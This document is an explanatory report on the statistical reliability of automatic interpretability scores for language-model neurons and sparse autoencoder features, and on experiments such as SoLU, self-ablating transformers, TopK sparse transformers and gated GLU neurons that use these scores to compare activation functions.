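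The ranking of the designs also changed with the subject model. On Apertus, Matryoshka had the highest mean simulation score of the three instead of the lowest. But the Apertus SAEs differed in more than design, since the Matryoshka version had a smaller dictionary and trained for more than twice as many steps as the BatchTopK one.

Three designs in two models are too few to estimate how much design matters in general. Including a clearly worse design would have increased the share of variance due to design. The researchers say their variance estimates are approximate because they did not test every combination of settings, and they don't claim that the result holds for other scorers, layers or SAE designs.

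### The sampling error of a model-level score

Even a perfectly stable pipeline gives an uncertain average when it covers only a sample of neurons. If the scores of individual neurons have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B in two models, and the researcher samples *n* neurons from each, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

SE = √(σ_A²/*n* + σ_B²/*n*)

If the scores in two models each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and 50 neurons are sampled from each model, each mean score has a standard error of 0.2/√50, or 0.028, and the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.04. The mean scores of two equally interpretable models would then be within 0.08 of each other in about 95 per cent of such comparisons. A difference of 0.08 is more than half of GPT-2 XL's average score of 0.12 to 0.15.

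| Neurons per model | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 800 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 3,200 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Halving the sampling error of a mean score takes four times as many neurons. A gap of 0.02 between two models' mean scores means little unless the researchers scored about 800 neurons in each model.

The same formula shows that the gap between the Matryoshka and standard SAEs on Pythia did not come from which features were sampled. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.435 and 0.221, so with 250 features from each, the standard error of the gap is 0.031. The gap is 0.154, five times the standard error. With 100 features from each, the smallest sample the team mentions, it would still be three times the standard error.

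Scoring more neurons doesn't reduce an error that affects all of them at once. The means of the five Pythia draws had a standard deviation of 0.24. If researchers scored two models on independent draws that varied this much, the difference between the models' average scores would have a standard error of about 0.34.

Using the same draw for both models can remove much of this error. On the same-numbered draws, Pythia's lead over Apertus was 0.055, 0.068, 0.063, −0.004 and 0.004. A researcher who compared Pythia's fourth draw with Apertus's third would have found scores of 0.081 for Pythia and 0.459 for Apertus, a large lead for Apertus. This strongly supports scoring all models in a comparison in one run with the same settings, and repeating the whole run.

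### Repeatability in other studies

Average detection-type scores look much steadier in Jin and colleagues' comparison of SAE training methods on Gemma 2 2B. For each of 128 features sampled per SAE, a language model read the explanation and picked which of 15 new passages would activate the feature.

Replacing the judge, GPT-5-mini, with the larger GPT-5 changed the averages of the five methods by less than 0.01 and did not change their order. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the method.

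Across five SAE training runs with different random seeds, four of the methods averaged between 0.930 and 0.931, with reported variation of 0.005 to 0.012 around each mean. The averages were highly repeatable, but the four methods were indistinguishable on this score. Retraining adds variation that neuron scores don't have, because neurons are fixed parts of the subject model.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tests whether a difference in scores holds when the pipeline changes. For each feature, a judge reads the explanation and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge got the ranking exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest.

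The researchers repeated the comparison on six of the SAEs with every combination of two explainers and two judges, and the gap persisted on average. Both groups of features come from the same SAE and go through the same pipeline, so an explainer or judge that raises all the scores would leave the gap intact. The choice of explainer or judge is more likely to affect a comparison between two subject models.

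### What to report with a score

The ETH team proposes a minimum checklist for papers that publish automatic scores:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
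| Stability | At least one measure, such as the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked units |

It also proposes checking stability before interpreting any difference, by repeating the evaluation several times while varying one factor, by default the draw. It advises caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap among top-ranked units is less than twice what chance would predict. None of the four metrics reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws or corpora in either model, so the team's own pipeline fails the check. Five draws on Pythia took 5,970 calls to language models and about six hours, which is practical for a few hundred units but not for a whole layer.

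The checklist leaves out the simulator, the model that does the scoring, which the team held fixed. Changing the simulator alone can shift an average substantially, so its name and version also belong on the list. The stability check also concerns single units more than averages. A set of scores can have an ICC near 0 while its mean stays steady, as in the corpus experiment, or a high ICC while its mean shifts. For a claim about two models, it is more useful to report each model's mean on every draw, using the same draws for both, and the standard error of the difference.

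A score that passes the check could still be wrong. The researchers tested whether scores repeat (reliability), not whether they measure interpretability (validity). The same inflated score can recur on every draw if the explanation is too broad or the judge relies on a cue in the test items.

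## Scores used to judge activation functions

Some researchers use interpretability scores to decide how to build a model. They train two language models that differ mainly in the activation function and compare how well people or other language models can explain the neurons. They want a model whose own neurons are interpretable, so that nobody has to train a sparse autoencoder on it afterwards. One reason to avoid autoencoders, according to *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), is that they reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, so steering a model through them always introduces some loss.

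Retraining a model can change what its neurons respond to, how often they fire and how well the model predicts text. Any of these changes can affect the score, so the result is harder to interpret than a comparison of two explanations for the same neuron.

### Softmax linear units

Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022, the year before OpenAI introduced the simulation score, so people rated the neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from GELU, which is approximately *x* multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on *x*. They replaced that number with the softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

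SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The activation function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value across the layer, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, but they become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of that size.

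SoLU should discourage polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, these neurons arise when a layer has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each concept is spread over several neurons and the concepts overlap. SoLU shrinks the activations for a concept spread over many neurons and preserves those for a concept assigned to a single neuron, so training favors representing a concept with a single neuron.

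SoLU alone made the models perform like standard models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following the activation function with a LayerNorm, which rescales each token's activations to a standard size. With this addition, SoLU models of 1 to 64 layers performed like standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. The largest had about 50 billion parameters.

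Three of the researchers then rated 60 neurons from the standard model and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes. They saw the neurons in random order and didn't know which model each belonged to. For each neuron, they spent one to two minutes looking at about 20 passages with its strong activations highlighted, and marked it interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings.

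The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent in the models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the 64-layer model. With 60 neurons in each group, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the 64-layer result is compatible with no gain. The evidence for a gain in the smaller models is much stronger, because the gain appeared at four sizes, with 240 neurons of each kind in total.

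The size of the gain also depended on the rater. One rater found about 20 per cent of the standard neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40 per cent, and all three put SoLU neurons at about 60 per cent. After discussing the ratings, the team had the impression that the stricter rater was less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU pushes small activations towards zero, so this rater would have seen the largest difference between the two kinds of passage.

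Elhage and colleagues later warned in a note added to the paper that strongly activating passages show only whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly. They now think this is probably a poor guide for experiments on architecture, especially when the design encourages strong activations to have a single meaning, as SoLU does. They point to a better approach in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which examined examples from the full range of activations. The same objection applies to top-and-random simulation scores.

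### What the extra normalisation lets through

LayerNorm helps performance, but it may also undo part of what SoLU does. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a token's activations across the layer and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows two patterns going through both steps, without LayerNorm's learned scale and shift.

| Input to four neurons | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
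| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

After SoLU, the peak of the spread-out pattern is about a ninth of the peak of the concentrated one. LayerNorm raises this ratio to more than half and returns the spread-out pattern to exactly its input values. A model can therefore keep using concepts spread over many neurons, as long as no strong neuron is active on the same token. These concepts would be hard to notice from the activations after SoLU alone.

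Elhage and colleagues suspect that this explains at least part of the recovered performance. One of them checked a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as adjectives for parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal, and he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after.

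In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) later searched a one-layer SoLU model for activations that were small before LayerNorm but had a large effect on the model's predictions, and no such group stood out. They did the work at a hackathon and warn that they had not carefully checked the results, so their finding does little to weaken the original evidence.

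LayerNorm also makes a SoLU neuron's activation partly a matter of convention. Because LayerNorm removes any overall scaling of a token's activations, dividing by the softmax's denominator has no effect on what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model using *x* · exp(*x*) instead would behave identically. But the recorded activations would differ. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and one of them has an input of 3 on two tokens. The other three have inputs of 0 on the first token and 3 on the second. The neuron's activations are 2.6 and 0.75 under SoLU, but 60 on both tokens under *x* · exp(*x*). An explanation's simulation score could therefore depend on which version the researcher records, although the model is the same. Using correlation as the score doesn't remove the difference, because the scaling changes from token to token.

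### OpenAI's sparse activation function

OpenAI extended the idea to automatic scores in 2023. Its announcement lists three ways the team raised scores, including training the subject models with different activation functions. According to the credits in the paper by Bills and colleagues, at least one of these was a sparse activation function, which Gabriel Goh suggested, and Jeff Wu ran and analysed the experiments.

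The announcement doesn't include how much the score improved, how sparse the activations were, or whether the models became worse at predicting text. The result is evidence that an activation function can affect the score, but not that the resulting neurons are easier to understand, since a change in activation density alone could have the same effect.

### Gates that work only during training

Another way to encourage neurons to specialise is to restrict them during training and lift the restriction afterwards. *Self-Ablating Transformers* adds gating weights that rate each neuron and attention head by its relevance to the current text. The gate keeps the *k* highest-rated units and switches off the rest. Each text passes through the model in two parallel streams, one with the gates and one without, and training minimises the sum of their prediction errors. The finished model has no gates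 and the same structure as a standard transformer.

An all-or-nothing choice doesn't show how a small change in a rating would affect the error, so the method uses smooth weights when it updates the model. It divides each rating by the gap between the *k*-th and the next-highest rating, then applies a softmax. With ratings of 5, 3, 2 and 0 and *k* = 2, the gap is 1 and the smooth weights are about 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01. The forward pass keeps the first two units in full, while the updates use the smooth weights, so training can still make a unit that just missed selection more relevant.

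The researchers trained eight-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of two million short stories written in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. They tried *k* = 1, 2, 4 and 8 in two variants. The local variant chooses units separately in each layer, while the global variant uses a first pass through the whole network to choose the units for all layers.

Because money and time were limited, the team computed simulation scores for only one of the eight gated models, the global variant with *k* = 2. GPT-4o mini was the examiner for every neuron in this model. The mean score was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the standard model, and the distribution of scores shifted upwards. Because the team scored every neuron, the gap can't be due to which neurons were sampled, but it could be due to a difference between two training runs, since the paper reports only one result for each setting.

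The gated model was also worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 6.66 against 5.73 for the standard model. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the prediction error that training minimises, so the gated model's loss was about 0.15 higher. The losses of SoLU and standard models mostly differed by no more than 0.01. According to the paper's abstract, self-ablation does not compromise performance, and according to the main text, it raises perplexity by no more than 20 per cent, but the figures for the global model with *k* = 8 show a rise of 22 per cent. A weaker model might have simpler neurons just because it has learned less. Comparing the gated model with an equally weak standard model would test this.

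The paper's title claims more interpretability with less sparsity. The evidence for lower sparsity is the L1 norm, a sum of absolute values, which was 0.73 for the scored model and 0.44 for the standard one. The paper describes this norm as a measure of activations in its introduction and as a sum of the model's weights in its methods. A norm of the weights doesn't show how often neurons fire, and a norm of the activations mixes how often they fire with how strongly. For example, a neuron that fires on 100 tokens at a strength of 1 adds 100 to the sum, while one that fires on 50 tokens at a strength of 4 adds 200, although it fires half as often.

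The researchers think interpretability rose because neurons specialised and each task came to rely on fewer parts of the model, not because less of the model was active. This is plausible given the training method. The gated stream has to predict text from a few units, which could push those units to make large contributions, while training does not push the ungated stream to silence the others. The model could then have both large values and specialised neurons.

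An analysis with Neuron to Graph, which describes neurons by patterns of tokens, gives some evidence of specialisation in the gated model. In layer 4, counting from zero, neurons responded to three types of token in the gated model and eight in the standard one. In the first four layers, the number of types was no lower in the gated model, and a related measure of variety was mostly higher. The paper doesn't give the share of tokens on which neurons fire or scores for each layer, so it's unclear whether the rise of 0.05 came from the later layers or from a change in density.

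### Keeping eight neurons per layer

The researchers behind *Sparse Transformer* made the restriction permanent. Each feed-forward layer in their model computes

output = *V*_out · TopK(ReLU(*V*_in *x*))

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the *K* largest of the remaining activations and sets the others to zero. In the main model, each of the five layers has 8,192 neurons and *K* is 8, so on average a neuron can be active on at most one token in 1,024. Unlike SoLU, this function leaves no small activations in which the model could represent other concepts, because only those eight neurons contribute to what the layer adds to the residual stream.

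The team trained 35 models on TinyStories with different widths and values of *K*, including dense models without TopK. It scored only the main sparse model and the three dense models whose detection scores rose with width. For each of 100 random neurons per model, 10 of the 20 test excerpts activated the neuron and 10 did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% interval | Above guessing |
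|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.065 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.105 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.167 |
| Sparse, *K* = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.366 |

The paper reports that the sparse model scored 43 per cent higher than the loss-matched dense model, 0.866 against 0.605. A judge would score 0.5 by guessing, and measured from that baseline the sparse model's score is 3.5 times the dense model's, a gain of about 250 per cent. The share of wrong answers fell by two-thirds, from 39.5 to 13.4 per cent.

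The same result can therefore appear as a gain of 43 or 250 per cent. The larger figure is very unstable because the dense model's accuracy is close to chance. The interval for that accuracy, 0.55 to 0.65, allows a ratio anywhere from 2.4 to 7.3. The plain difference of 0.26 is the safest number to quote. It is more than seven times its standard error, so the choice of neurons can't explain it.

The paper attributes the gain to sparsity and not width, because the dense model of the same width scored only 0.667. But sparsity can raise a detection score both by giving each neuron a single meaning and by making an equally inaccurate explanation harder to catch. In the invented example below, each of two neurons has an explanation that covers every excerpt on which the neuron fires and four times as many on which it doesn't, so both explanations are wrong for 80 per cent of the excerpts they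 cover.

| | Neuron that fires rarely | Neuron that fires often |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts on which it fires | 2% | 15% |
| Excerpts the explanation covers | 10% | 75% |
| Silent excerpts wrongly accepted | 8% | 71% |
| Expected detection accuracy | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The gap between the last two numbers is as large as the gap between the sparse and dense models. Dense ReLU neurons probably fire far more often than TopK neurons, and this difference could account for some of the measured gain.

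The paper has other evidence that the sparse neurons are simpler. The team inspected 20 random neurons by hand, four from each layer, at strong, medium and weak activations, which addresses part of Anthropic's later warning about its own ratings. One neuron in layer 2 fires on "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson", and at a tenth of its peak activation it still fires on "learned that". Other descriptions fit less well at low strength. A neuron in layer 3 fires on the colon or dash before a surprising object appears in a story, but it also fires weakly on "It" in a sentence about throwing away a telephone. The team didn't inspect dense neurons in the same way, so these results don't show how much better the sparse model is.

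For 16 prompts with one clearly expected next word, the team switched off all but a few chosen neurons in the sparse model. A median of 12 neurons was enough to keep at least 95 per cent of the word's original probability. This test doesn't use explanations, so it avoids their weaknesses, but again there is no dense model to compare with.

A further experiment suggests why dense neurons score badly. The team trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from roughly 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined parts of the body, verbs that follow "they", words that follow "together" and expressions of time. A one-line description can't cover such a neuron. The superposition hypothesis predicts that compressing many specialised neurons into a few would produce neurons like this.

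To predict text equally well, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model. According to the formula the team fitted to the 35 models, keeping the loss constant while reducing *K* from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width. They expect this trade-off between sparsity and width to be manageable in larger models, but so far they have tested it only on children's stories.

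### Gated neurons and negative activations

Many current models use activation functions that OpenAI's procedure wasn't designed for. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative called GEGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, explain that a neuron in such a model has two sets of input weights. One produces a gate value and the other an input value, and the neuron's activation is

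*a* = Swish(*x*_gate) · *x*_in, where Swish(*x*) = *x* / (1 + exp(−*x*))

Swish is close to *x* for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones, but dips slightly below zero in between. The activation can therefore be positive or negative, and each sign can arise in two ways.

| Gate value | Input value | Swish of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
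| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1.3 | 3 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| −1.3 | −3 | −0.28 | 0.84 |

A GELU neuron's negative activations are always small, so little is lost when the procedure shows them to the explainer as 0. A gated neuron's negative activations can be as large as its positive ones, and they have a meaning of their own because they subtract the neuron's output weights from the residual stream instead of adding them. The explainer still receives them as 0, and the simulator can't predict them because its scale starts at 0.

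The cost to the score is easy to estimate. Take a neuron that is near zero on most tokens, and let *P* be the sum of its squared positive activations and *N* the sum of its squared negative ones. An explanation that predicts every positive activation perfectly and 0 elsewhere has a correlation of about

*r* = √[ *P* / (*P* + *N*) ]

If the two sums are equal, the score can't exceed about 0.71. If the negative sum is four times the positive one, the limit is 0.45. Clipping the real activations at zero before computing the correlation would remove this limit, but the score would then cover only the neuron's positive activations.

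One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows how much this can leave out. Its output weights point towards the word "again". Gerstner and Schütze ran about 20 million tokens through the model and found that 67.7 per cent of the neuron's activations were negative because the gate was positive and the input was negative. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They found no obvious pattern when both values were positive. The pattern was clearest when both were negative, which happened on 17 per cent of tokens and gives small positive activations. The strongest of these often came where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once".

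An explainer given only this neuron's strongest positive activations would get the cases without a pattern, so the neuron would look uninterpretable. Choi and colleagues' method for Llama explains the positive and negative directions separately, which deals with the clipping. But it still merges the two ways an activation can reach each sign, so larger activations would still hide the "again" cases.

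These problems affect any comparison between activation functions that includes a gated one. Suppose a GELU model and a SwiGLU model have equally understandable neurons. With OpenAI's original procedure, the SwiGLU model would probably score lower because of its negative activations. Scoring positive and negative activations separately would remove much of this penalty, but the average would then cover two explanations per neuron in the SwiGLU model and one in the GELU model.

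### What each experiment held constant

The table compares the designs of the four experiments. The comparison does not appear in any of the publications, and the entries are this report's assessment of the methods described there.

| Condition | SoLU | OpenAI (2023) | Self-ablation | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Closely matched | Not stated | Not matched | Matched in the 1,024-neuron baseline |
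| Activation density | Not matched | Not stated | Not reported | Not matched |
| Layers | Same depth | Not stated | Same depth | Same depth |
| Neurons per layer | Same | Not stated | Same | Matched in the 8,192-neuron baseline |
| Explainer or rater | Same people, blinded | Not stated | Same model | Same model |
| Random-weight control | None reported | Not stated | None reported | None reported |

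SoLU has the fairest baseline, since the two models had the same size and nearly the same loss, but its interpretability measure is the one least trusted by the researchers who used it. The sparse model has no single fair baseline, because a dense model can match its width or its loss but not both, so the team was right to report the two comparisons separately. Plotting interpretability against loss for many models would instead let readers compare designs at any level of performance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* does this for models in which most weights are zero, and measures interpretability by the size of the smallest circuit that still performs a task. The 35 TopK models would allow a similar plot of explanation scores, which would also show whether the scores rise steadily as *K* falls.

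The SoLU, self-ablation and TopK papers don't report explanation scores or ratings by layer. If two models have the same number of layers, a random sample of neurons covers early and late layers about equally in both. But an average over that sample can't show whether a new activation function helps throughout the network or only in the first layers, where neurons often respond to single words. Elhage and colleagues thought SoLU made an especially large difference to early layers, where they had made almost no progress with standard models.

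Density is the hardest condition to match because sparse activation functions are designed to change it. A partial solution is to apply the TopK rule to the trained dense model only for scoring, setting all but the eight largest activations on each token to zero, then explaining and scoring what remains. If these neurons scored nearly as well as the sparse model's, most of the gain would come from having fewer nonzero activations. If their scores stayed near 0.6, the gain would come from what the sparse model learned in training.

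The missing random-weight control matters most for the TopK model. If the weights were random and a token's own embedding made up most of a layer's input, the same eight neurons would be active almost every time that token appeared. With 8,000 tokens in common use, each of the 8,192 neurons would be active for about eight of them, and the one or two most frequent tokens would account for most of its activity. "The word garden" would be a correct explanation of such a neuron and could score well, although the network had learned nothing. A random ReLU neuron without TopK would fire on about half of all tokens, and no short phrase would describe them.

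The sparse design might therefore have a large advantage before any training, much as autoencoder features score well in random networks. Nobody has tested this for TopK neurons. The only chance baseline *Sparse Transformer* reports is guessing, which scores 0.5. A direct test would need scores for 100 neurons from an untrained network of each design.
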